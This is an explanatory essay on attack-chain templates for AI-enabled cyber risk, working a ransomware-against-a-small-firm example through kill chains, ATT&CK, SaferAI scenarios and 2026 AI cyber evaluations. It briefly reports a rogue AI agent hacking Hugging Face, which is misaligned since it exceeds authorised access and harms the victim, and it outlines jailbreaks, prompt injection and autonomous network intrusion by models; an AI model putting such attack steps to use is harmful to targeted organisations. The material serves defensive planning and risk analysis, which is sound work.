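# Attack-chain templates in AI risk scenario planning, and where they suggest defences should sit

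## What an attack-chain template is and where it came from

An attack chain is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause a given harm. Security specialists also call it a kill chain, a term borrowed from the military. An attack-chain template is a blank form that divides such a sequence into fixed phases, with set questions under each one. Planners fill it in to produce a scenario, which is a concrete account of who attacks whom, by what route and with what harm. They can then look through the steps for places to put a safeguard, which is anything that prevents, detects or limits the harm, such as a spam filter, a backup or a law.

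Risk analysts and red teams (people who play the attacker to test a system or a plan) use these templates to think about AI-enabled attacks that have not happened yet, or have happened only in a weaker form. A simple example can show how the templates work. A criminal group breaks into a small firm's computers, encrypts its files with ransomware (a program that locks data until the victim pays) and demands money for the key. Groups did this for years before AI was useful to them, so the example also raises the question of what AI adds.

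### The four-phase template

BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs free courses on AI safety, publishes a template with four phases. Each phase has a leading question and three blanks.

| Phase | Leading question | What the analyst fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Capability emergence | What new AI ability makes the attack possible? | The capability; how far today's AI is from it; the warning signs that would come first |
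| Access and weaponisation | How does the attacker get the capability and prepare it? | The access method (open-source model, API jailbreak, internal deployment or stolen weights); the preparation steps, such as fine-tuning, connecting tools or gathering resources; the time this takes, in hours, days or months |
| Initial breach | What is the first domino to fall? | The system or person that gives the attacker a way in; how the AI carries out the first strike; whether anyone would notice |
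| Escalation cascade | How does the first success compound? | How the attack spreads or scales; three defences "that should work but don't"; the point of no return |

In the access row, weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions. An open-source model is one whose developer has released the weights publicly. An API lets customers use a model that stays on the company's machines, and a jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Internal deployment means use inside the company that built the model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task.

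In the last phase, BlueDot Impact asks the analyst to name three safeguards that fail and the moment after which nobody can stop the attack. Assuming failure is reasonable, because people trust the defences they already have, and a scenario that ends at the first spam filter is not much use for finding weaknesses. But the analyst names three failures because the template requires three, and a reader of the finished scenario can easily mistake them for a finding. Some attacks also have no point of no return. For example, a small firm with a clean backup can recover even after a ransomware group has encrypted every file on its network.

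The form has no blanks for who the attacker is, what they want, how much harm follows or how likely the whole sequence is. Its only question about likelihood concerns detection at the initial breach. An analyst who wants a full scenario has to add the missing details.

Asking what AI makes possible also requires a baseline, the level of risk when attackers get no meaningful help from AI. For ransomware, the baseline is already high. Uplift is how much AI raises an attacker's success rate, number of attempts or reach, compared with working without AI. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), separates capability uplift, which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous.

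A newcomer who can now write ransomware, but never could before, has gained capability uplift. An established group gains throughput uplift when it sends twenty times as many tailored emails with the same staff. The template's leading question fits the established group poorly, because its attack was already possible. The sample answers BlueDot Impact prints in the form, such as "Superhuman persuasion" and "Novel exploit discovery", also steer users towards abilities that nobody had before.

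### How the template appears in teaching

BlueDot Impact says it has trained 12,000 people. Most of them start with its *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour online course in which groups of about eight read, write and then discuss the material with a facilitator. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) A group in Geneva describes the third week, "Pathways to Harm", as a step-by-step story or "kill chain" in its outline of the course, *Preparing for Advanced AI*.

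BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* has a 50-minute part titled "Break the kill chain". The readings just before it, in *Unit 5*, cover AI-enabled coups, pandemics, infrastructure collapse and gradual disempowerment, which is the slow loss of human influence as people hand decisions over to AI. One participant, in an account also called *Technical AI Safety*, reports writing a full kill chain for gradual disempowerment, a threat with no attacker in the ordinary sense.

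BlueDot Impact has also used chains to get projects started. In *A BlueDot Incubator v1*, its staff describe a week in which seven participants worked through threat models and produced six documents, each pairing a problem with a solution. Staff left the week with a "builder template" that leads from kill-chain analysis to a plan of action, and they set aside two days of the next round for exploring problems and developing kill chains. The chain is meant to help people turn a vague worry into something they could build. Staff judged the week by its documents, pitches and prospects for new organisations, so it remains unclear whether the chains themselves were any good.

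None of these courses or accounts mentions the four-phase form by name, so its exact place in the teaching is only a reasonable guess. The courses also change quickly. The newer outline of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* covers loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, but has no item about kill chains.

### From military targeting to the seven-stage kill chain

The original kill chain described an attacker's own operation. US targeting doctrine sets out six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. It is called a "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process, which gave military planners a reason to look for weak steps in their own operations. The US Air Force used it to find gaps in its surveillance.

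In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a white paper from the arms and aerospace company Lockheed Martin, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) reversed this by treating a computer intrusion as the enemy's chain, whose weak links defenders could exploit. They cite earlier work that modelled roadside bomb attacks in the same way, from the attackers' funding to the explosion.

Their complaint was about how organisations defended networks at the time. Muller (2024), in *Cybersecurity in practice*, a history of the idea that draws on several years of fieldwork in security organisations, describes the older attitude. Defenders thought of attacks as viruses that struck at random, and they answered with patches and antivirus software. That did little against trained teams, some of them apparently spying for a state, who picked out an organisation and kept coming back for years. (Muller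 dates the white paper's first appearance to 2010.)

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for example by collecting email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target. Lockheed Martin's incident team mostly saw email attachments, websites and USB sticks between 2004 and 2010.
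4. Exploitation: the code runs, through a software flaw or because a user opens the file.
5. Installation: the intruder leaves a program behind that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which gives the intruder hands-on access.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder steals, alters or blocks data, or moves on to other machines.

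An intruder has to get through all seven stages, which is the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". This is true of a single attempt, provided that every stage is necessary, but it is too strong a claim about the adversary, as the paper's own worked example shows.

In that example one group makes three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block delivery and, in doing so, discover an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw that they had no defence against. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and new delivery. The defences at those two stages are useless, but a defence elsewhere in the chain still works. By June the defenders have used what they learned to put detection and blocking at every stage from weaponisation to command and control.

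So a defence at one link is enough to stop a single attempt, but stopping a group that keeps trying requires defences at most of the links. Intruders reuse tools because new ones are expensive, and a defender who studies each attempt can force them to replace more and more. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that persistent attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders. That conclusion fits Lockheed Martin's situation, because the same groups came back and the company had analysts to study their previous attempts. A small firm may face a ransomware group only once and have nobody on staff to keep records. For an attack that nobody has carried out yet, there are no earlier attempts to study.

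### ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers do

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, built ATT&CK, a catalogue of observed attacker behaviour that is larger and looser than a single attack chain. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes a tactic as a short-term aim, such as getting into a network, and a technique as a means to that aim, such as an email with a malicious attachment. Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. An attacker need not pursue every tactic or follow a fixed order, so ATT&CK gives analysts steps they can assemble into a chain rather than one set sequence.

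ATT&CK grew out of exercises that MITRE ran on a live part of its own corporate network, where it set up a research environment in 2010. Staff assumed that intruders would get in, so they staged attacks and measured how well defenders detected them. They needed one list of real attackers' habits that the attacking team could copy and the defending team could score itself against. The first version, in September 2013, dealt mainly with Windows machines. The public release in May 2015 had 96 techniques under 9 tactics.

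The catalogue has grown a good deal since. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for Enterprise, the part that covers organisations' networks. Older descriptions list 14 tactics because they predate April, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment" (*Updates*, 2026, for April).

Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. For example, it includes the standard Windows command that shows a computer's network settings, because intruders run it to find out where they are. Support staff also run it legitimately, so an alarm on every use would overwhelm analysts. Strom and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from adversary emulation, in which testers copy the known behaviour of a particular attacker. An emulation of the ransomware group would use only methods that investigators have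 seen it use, while a red team would try whatever might work.

### What changes when the chain starts with AI

| | Four-phase template | Seven-stage kill chain | ATT&CK (Enterprise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 4 phases | 7 stages | 15 tactics, 227 techniques |
| Starting point | A new AI capability | An intruder studying a target | An intruder's aims, at first only after a break-in, now also before it |
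| Raw material | Imagined futures | Military doctrine and observed intrusions | Observed behaviour of many attackers |
| Who fills it in | Learners, risk analysts, red teams | An organisation's security analysts, after each attempt | MITRE, with outside contributors |

The most important difference between the two chains is where they start. Lockheed Martin's begins with an intruder searching conference websites for email addresses. The AI template begins with a capability that has appeared or might appear, and the attacker enters only in the second phase, to obtain it.

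The small firm has no say over whether a developer releases a model's weights, how well the developer guards them or how easily the model can be jailbroken. Its own defences begin at the initial breach. AI developers and governments can act earlier, but a chain that starts with reconnaissance leaves them out. That seems the best argument for putting the capability first. The drawback is less detail about the later stages, where the firm can act, because everything from delivery to actions on objectives has to fit into two phases.

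It also changes the evidence for the first phase. A firm may find traces of reconnaissance in its web logs, but analysts have to forecast a capability that does not exist yet, and forecasts about AI quickly become outdated. Some of what analysts once had to imagine has now been documented. MITRE's October release adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

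AI can enter an attack chain after the first step. The Berkman Klein Center's *Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) summarises a chain that the security writer Bruce Schneier and coauthors proposed for attacks on AI systems. It opens with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into material that an AI system reads. It also has seven steps, but reconnaissance comes third, after the attacker is inside. Schneier and his coauthors advise defenders to assume that the first step will succeed and to break the chain at a later step.

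### The claimed benefits

Rodriguez and colleagues credit the seven-stage chain with giving defenders a common language and helping them find the points in an attack where they could intervene. MITRE (2026) also promotes ATT&CK as a common language. In the ransomware case, three people can agree that "AI will make ransomware worse" while one pictures better emails, another faster discovery of software flaws, and the third quicker movement through a network once the group is inside. Filling in a template shows these differences. It also records assumptions, so if one analyst writes that preparation takes days, a colleague who thinks it takes months can dispute that estimate.

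These are sensible expectations more than results. Rodriguez and colleagues state them as background, then test AI models rather than the effect of chains on defenders' decisions. Muller is more cautious and argues that ready-made categories shape what analysts see as a threat, including what they leave out.

A staff member at BlueDot Impact tried breaking risks into scenarios, scenarios into steps, and steps into possible interventions, as part of more than 100 hours of work on AI safety strategy. The method produced potentially thousands of interventions, but it leaned "very heavily towards small point solutions" and away from larger changes that might fix many things at once.

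## Choosing which scenarios to write and how finely to divide them

In the trial at BlueDot Impact, about 5 major risks became some 25 scenarios and 125 steps, which left BlueDot's staff member with an unmanageable number of interventions. AI models could write a passable first draft of the analysis, but turning the results into a plan was much harder. Some interventions conflicted, such as restricting open-weight models and spreading access to AI widely. Others belonged to different timescales, and the method offered no way to rank them. The results often resembled a strategy to "muddle through doing generally good things".

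The staff member looked for a list of risks in a repository from MIT, found it poor, and reviewed more than 30 resources before settling on BlueDot's own article. Spelling out the harm before writing any scenario helped a great deal. If the harm is "a small firm cannot open its files and loses a month's income", the writer knows where the chain has to end, whereas "AI-enabled cybercrime" could lead almost anywhere. Anyone using the four-phase template should therefore write the harm down first.

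BlueDot's staff member also tried two ways of planning that do not start from scenarios. In the top-down version, the planner takes a broad category such as misuse, asks what measures would give real confidence that the risk had fallen, and makes those measures more specific. The planner uses attack chains only at the end, to test the measures against particular cases. For ransomware, a planner might start from "any small firm can recover within days" and work down to who pays for the backups.

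The other version maps milestones, and BlueDot's has five: developers can control advanced AI; they deploy only AI they can control; they do not use it to dominate everyone else; most people keep some economic power as work is automated; and people use the resulting abundance well. The staff member found that this gave clearer direction, let different groups take charge of different milestones, and helped identify actions that serve several at once, such as buying time. The order was less reliable, because a struggle over power could break out while developers were still trying to coordinate. These findings come from one person's experience of planning for the whole field of AI safety. Someone planning only for ransomware has far fewer combinations to cover and can still start from scenarios.

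### From hundreds of combinations to nine

Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, describes the same rapid growth in the number of combinations in forecasting. Three possible timelines for AGI and three levels of difficulty for technical safety make nine scenarios. Hua and Belfield, who studied EU competition law under different AI futures, used five factors, which gave 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors, which gave more than 15 million. People can usually reason through four to six factors at most.

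Hua and Belfield looked at each factor separately, which hides the effect of combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts and used a computer to group their forecasts into four scenarios. Four is a manageable number, but the scenarios' quality depends on the forecasts, and AI experts disagree widely.

Cyberattacks have a longer record to draw on. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) narrowed down the possible attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. They described each possible attack by its actor (who attacks), target (who suffers) and vector (the type of attack). They left out the attacker's intent and the target's defences because the other three largely determine them.

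For targets, they grouped the critical sectors on US and UK government lists into four types: organisations rich in money or data, such as banks and hospitals; those that interest spies, such as defence firms; those that depend on industrial control systems, such as water companies; and transport and emergency services. For vectors, they began with Google DeepMind's list of attack types. But an entry such as phishing (tricking people with fraudulent messages) covers only one step of an attack, so cybersecurity experts helped them describe whole attacks.

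SaferAI classified actors using a five-level scale of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The scale comes from a report on protecting AI model weights from theft, written by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organisation RAND. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists. OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states, comparable to about 1,000 leading specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. The scale rates operations, so SaferAI's "OC3 actor" is one that can carry out OC3 operations but nothing harder. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* uses the same levels. A shared scale is useful because different analysts mean roughly the same thing by "OC3", which is seldom true of a word like "sophisticated".

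Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, put the number of possible combinations at 560. Four filters cut them down. The team favoured attacks that have been common in the past, such as ransomware against companies. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept an attack only if they expected AI to provide uplift that was more than negligible, and they dropped near-duplicates. Nine scenarios remained:

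| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisation rich in money or data | Fraudulent messages, including business email scams |
| OC2 | Organisation rich in money or data | Bought passwords, then data theft and extortion |
| OC2 | Organisation rich in money or data | Phishing and password-stealing software, to sell the access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisation rich in money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
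| OC3 | Small company | Ransomware, through a flaw in internet-facing software |
| OC3 | Large company | Ransomware, through a flaw in internet-facing software |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | Sabotage, by crossing from the office network to the control systems |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | Sabotage, by crossing from the office network to the control systems |
| OC5 | Organisation of interest to spies | Espionage with malware that keeps changing its form |

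The small and large versions are meant to explore whether AI lets attackers take on bigger, better-defended victims. The list also includes the ransomware group and the small firm, but in a narrower form than before. This group gets in through a software flaw, so the same group sending emails would need another scenario. It also uses double extortion, encrypting the files and threatening to publish stolen copies.

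### What the filters leave out

Six of the nine scenarios concern organisations rich in money or data. None concerns transport or emergency services, which together make up one of SaferAI's four types of target. Murray and colleagues say that they often had to narrow a scenario to estimate it well, and that wider coverage would take many more models. They do not claim that the list covers all cyber risk, or that airports and ambulance services face little of it.

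Adding together the harm from the nine scenarios could count some of it twice, because the criminals who sell access in one scenario may sell it to a ransomware group in another. SaferAI also measures all harm in US dollars for simplicity, though it acknowledges that cyberattacks can cause psychological harm and deaths.

A more serious drawback of preferring common attacks is that it can leave out new kinds. Experts told the team that AI might lead to new actors attacking new targets by new means, such as an AI agent using AI worms against self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues admit in the methodology paper that their selection favours familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds will probably be a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

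That was in December 2025, so the 12 months are now almost up. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. None of the nine scenarios has an AI agent as the attacker, so a planner who had only those scenarios would have had nothing prepared for this attack. Still, one incident does not make new attacks a large share of the total, and SaferAI's bet may have been right on average.

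At first, the realism filter worries me less than it should, because "hobbyists cannot attack a power station" is true at the baseline.

If analysts exclude attacks that nobody carries out today, they can't find out whether that would change once hobbyists have capable AI. The practical reason for excluding them is that the baseline number of attempts is zero, so analysts can't estimate AI's effect as a multiple of that number. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats need a different kind of modelling.

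Scenarios also go out of date. The ransomware group Cl0p was once well known for double extortion, but now increasingly steals data without encrypting anything. A small firm that had planned only for encryption might have excellent backups but no plan for responding to a threat to publish its customer records.

An analyst can catch many wrongly excluded scenarios by keeping a list of those rejected and recording which filter removed each one. Those rejected as "unrealistic" are worth reviewing whenever a much stronger model comes out. It also helps to reserve one place in the final set for an attack with no precedent, and to check whether any type of target has no scenario.

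### How many steps a scenario needs

The analyst then has to decide how finely to divide each scenario. The four-phase template, the seven-stage kill chain and ATT&CK's tactics all describe an attack as a list of steps. An attack tree is more detailed and can show many routes, while a chain usually follows one. The tree starts from the attacker's goal, such as locking the small firm's files, and branches into the ways of reaching it. The group might get in by email, through a software flaw or with a bought password, and each branch divides again.

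SaferAI considered building attack trees and decided against it, for three reasons. A tree needs a specific network, and no single network can represent all small firms, since AI may help attackers more against some networks than others. Data about specific set-ups is scarce. And a full tree has so many branches that experts might never finish the estimates, let alone work out how they depend on each other.

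These are good reasons for someone modelling thousands of firms at once, but weaker ones for a firm that wants to protect its own network, because it knows which network to draw. It can also use the tree without probabilities to look for unguarded routes.

SaferAI chose ATT&CK's tactics, of which there were 14 at the time, over the seven-stage chain. A longer list of tactics can describe both a hobbyist's short attack and a state's long one. A tactic goes into a scenario only if failure at that point would stop the whole attack. The team then used four rules to decide whether to split a tactic into techniques:

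- The techniques must call for different measures of AI ability. Writing a convincing email and finding a software flaw do, for example.
- Each technique must be essential to the scenario. ATT&CK contains many that matter only in special circumstances.
- The analyst must know enough about how the attacker works. A state agency's methods are often secret or highly varied, so "initial access" stays whole.
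- The step must be one at which attackers often fail. If they nearly always succeed, more detail will hardly change the result.

When SaferAI does split a tactic into techniques, it records how they combine. AND means the attacker needs all of them. OR means any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, as when a group tries both emails and software flaws. CHOICE means any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. The methodology paper's example is stealing data through either a hidden network channel or an insider with a USB stick, where trying both would risk exposure. Marking a CHOICE as an OR would give the modelled attacker extra attempts. Each split tactic is in effect a small attack tree, which lets SaferAI use trees without building a full-sized one.

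Dividing a scenario into small steps makes each step easier to estimate and shows where a defence might matter, but it does not always make the overall estimate more accurate. An expert who considers whether a state agency could get into a network can allow for every route at once, including ones that nobody has written down. Once the analyst lists the routes, the estimate leaves out any that are missing from the list. Experts may also picture different attacks. Murray and colleagues warn that if one expert has a fake email in mind and another a stolen password, their combined answers may not describe a coherent attack. Finer detail also takes more of the experts' time, and a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore stops splitting a scenario when an expert can estimate each step and the steps capture the different ways AI could help.

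The right level of detail depends on who will use the scenario. For a workshop, four phases are enough, with extra lines for the attacker, the target and the harm. If the form were longer, participants with mixed backgrounds would argue about details that few of them could judge. Developers assessing a model need something close to SaferAI's level of detail, because they test models on fairly narrow tasks. They can match a test of finding software flaws to one technique, but hardly to a whole "initial breach".

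A network defender needs scenarios broken down into techniques, because alarms and security settings work against particular methods, and may also need an attack tree for the most valuable system. A small firm with no security staff would probably do better to go through the seven stages and check what defences it has at each one.

### What the EU expects from developers

The largest AI developers also have a regulatory reason to use scenarios. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to do this. Its drafters assumed that these rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

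Companies that sign the Code commit to examining four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They also have to look for others. For each risk, they write scenarios whose number and level of detail must be "appropriate", so the Code sets no minimum. They then model the pathways to harm with "at least state-of-the-art" methods, estimate probability and severity, and report the results to the EU's AI Office. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

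An attack chain would fit this description well, but the Code does not require one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template with sample scenario wording that they can change.

The choice of scenarios affects other duties under the Code. When developers test a model, they have to draw out its abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. A developer that considers only hobbyists can therefore run weaker tests than one that considers a professional ransomware group. A developer can also skip independent outside evaluation if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the developer foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, and it is less likely to foresee one if it puts little effort into scenarios. Other conditions, including benchmark scores, narrow this loophole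 but don't close it.

The Code is still voluntary, but the law behind it now has penalties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Following the Code does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the law. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the Commission has not yet requested any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

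In the meantime, officials have to judge for themselves whether a company's scenarios are "appropriate". The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, by Stan's count. The chairs who led the chapter's drafting had asked for an AI safety unit of 100.

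## Filling in the four phases

SaferAI's scenario of ransomware at a small company matches the running example and can supply the lines that the four-phase template lacks. The attackers get in through internet-facing software, such as a customer portal or a remote-login page. Murray and colleagues picture about ten people with roughly $1 million, who rent their ransomware from a larger gang in return for a share of the ransom. The target has 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. It handles the basics of security fairly well, but it can't work for long without its computers because it runs, for example, warehouses or shops. Suppose the harm is two weeks without taking or shipping orders, plus a threat to publish customer records.

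Once the attacker, target and harm are at the top of the sheet, the analyst can fill in the four phases. An entry is usable if a colleague could check it and find it wrong. The vague entries below all fail that test, though none is exactly false.

### Capability emergence

An entry such as "AI becomes good enough at hacking to attack companies by itself" is vague because no observation would settle whether it has happened.

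The strongest recent result from a published evaluation is in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Zero Energy is the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it tests models. AISI's staff had planted a way into earlier ranges but did not plant one in Zero Energy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 runs without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

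The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. An analyst who cites the result should include these conditions in the entry, because they are how the test differed from an attack.

Zero Energy is also the wrong comparison for this firm, because its designers followed many recommended security practices and the firm manages only the basics. An earlier AISI range, The Last Ones, simulates a small and weakly defended company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. An analyst who picks the most impressive result will date the relevant capability about seven months too late.

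In SaferAI's scenario, the group uses flaws that the software's maker has already fixed but the firm has not yet patched, so the form's sample answer "Novel exploit discovery" doesn't apply.

The remaining gap is mostly in evading detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a security evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85%. It scored 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

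Warning signs are hard to write because they expire. OpenAI has a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which a model can reach in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 that threshold would have made a reasonable warning sign. By mid-November OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with that rating, so an entry that still lists it describes the past. A better sign is one that hasn't appeared yet and would lead somebody to do something:

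> The *capability* is a model carrying out most of a break-in on a small, weakly defended network while one person supervises. The *gap* has been closed since April 2026 where nobody is defending the network, but it is still open where the model must hide from people who are watching. The *warning sign* is a clear rise in evasion scores, or success on a range with active defenders. The *response* is for the IT manager to check for both signs each quarter and, if either appears, review who reads the alarms.

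The evidence standard for this phase is a named test with its date, the state of the safeguards, and whatever the test left out.

### Access and weaponisation

The analyst needs to know which model the attacking group could use today, and at what cost. An entry such as "The attackers jailbreak a model or use an open-source one" doesn't provide this, because it only repeats two of the options printed in the form.

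Hosted models, which stay on the developer's machines, have become harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The 91.5% figure comes from the developer's own tests, and readers can easily overestimate or underestimate the protection it represents. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But attempts are not independent when the developer monitors accounts, and a whole attack needs many answers.

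OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a less-restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Many of these defenders had found that ordinary models refused their legitimate work. A criminal might try to steal a defender's account, a route missing from the form's list of access methods. The list also omits a route that attackers already use. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, says they are combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

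The main uncertainty with open-weight models is timing. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of them 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The July range comes from two kinds of test. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 trailed by about 4 months on narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of code, and by nearly 7 months on complete attacks in simulated networks. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

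The lag has stayed about the same since. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot with a closed one from Anthropic on three new ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is four or five months, depending on which release is used. This template should use the November one, because that is when criminals could first run the model on their own machines.

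A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, far behind leading US models on offensive tasks. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest range. If the 4-to-7-month lag continues, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. That is only an extrapolation, but it gives the analyst a date to revisit the sheet.

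Price also varies by model. AISI estimated that a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. A group with $1 million could easily afford a run at any of these prices.

As for preparation, the group already has servers and rented ransomware. In most cases, Murray and colleagues note, exploits circulate on criminal forums within a week of the patch. So the entry could be:

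The group gets access through an open-weight model about as capable as the best closed models of June 2026, available since November, or through a resold account. To prepare, it connects the model to tools it already has. The time needed is days. The entry is due for review in March 2027, or when an open-weight model completes AISI's hardest range.

"Days" is a judgement, and the entry should say so. The rest depends on release dates and published tests, which anyone can look up.

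### Initial breach

From this phase on, the best evidence is inside the firm. A planner can list what the firm exposes to the internet, who patches each item and how long the last urgent patch took. These details make the scenario specific to the firm, whereas "The AI finds a vulnerability in the company's systems" could describe any company.

Outside figures help show whether the answer is unusual. Murray and colleagues cite British findings from 2023 that one device in ten may remain unpatched four months after a fix comes out. They also cite a survey of companies with 100 to 250 employees, in which exploited flaws started 29% of ransomware incidents and stolen passwords started 30%. A sheet about the customer portal therefore covers a type of entry behind less than a third of such incidents, and stolen passwords should have their own sheet.

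Patching delay is also where AI may matter most. Imagine that criminals have a working exploit seven days after a patch appears. A firm that patches after 21 days is exposed for 14 of them, and one that patches after five days is not exposed at all. If AI cuts the seven days to a few hours, the slow firm's exposure grows from 14 days to nearly 21, and the careful firm's from none to almost five. These numbers are invented, but many others would also show faster exploits removing a protection that only the careful firm had. This helps explain why the NCSC, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), now wants organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet. Patching that quickly will be hard for a small firm, particularly if the surge of urgent updates described in The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* arrives at the same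 time.

BlueDot Impact's question about detection is "Would anyone notice at this stage?" The NCSC offers some comfort here, because the AI attack tools it has seen are noisy and so easy to detect, though it warns that future tools may be quieter. But noise only helps if somebody is there to hear it. Dwell time is how long intruders spend in a network before they strike. In figures that Murray and colleagues quote from the security company Secureworks, the average for ransomware fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. The answer therefore needs a number of hours:

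> The *entry point* is the customer portal, which a contractor patches monthly. The longest delay for an urgent fix in the past year was 21 days. The group's *method* is to use a flaw with a published fix, and AI lets it try more firms each week. For *detection*, the portal raises an alarm, but the contractor reads alarms only on weekdays, so a break-in on Friday evening could go unseen for about 60 hours.

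A patch log and a look at the contractor's hours would support or refute all of this except the method.

### Escalation cascade

The sentence "The ransomware spreads across the network and the company cannot recover" leaves out nearly everything a defender could act on. SaferAI's model lists the ways each later step can fail. If the intruders can't gain administrator privileges, they may be stuck on the first machine. If they can't move to other machines, they lock too little to make the company pay. If they overlook the backups, the company can restore its files. If they fail to copy any data out, they can't threaten to publish it.

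BlueDot Impact asks for three defences "that should work but don't", and the useful part of the answer is the reason each one fails. For this firm, the analyst might write that an administrator can switch off the antivirus program, cross the divisions within the network and delete the online backups. All three failures follow from one stolen account. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who fills in the three blanks one at a time can easily miss it.

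Some defences may hold as AI improves, but SaferAI's evidence for this deserves little weight. SaferAI had language models play security specialists and estimate how much AI would help at each step. At every level of AI ability, these simulated experts treated a properly divided network and offline backups as barriers that better AI could not overcome. SaferAI's instructions told one of them to be conservative about attackers' abilities and another to strongly emphasise the effectiveness of defences. The word "properly" also makes the judgement hard to test, since a division that intruders get across was presumably not a proper one. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into a simulated network that had been set up with considerable care.

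A restore test, in which staff rebuild a system from a backup and record how long it took, is better evidence. Staff can then answer the question about the point of no return in two parts, because this group both locks files and steals them. The firm can recover its files as long as it has a clean and fairly recent copy that the intruders can't reach, but no backup can make the customer records secret again once the group has copied them out.

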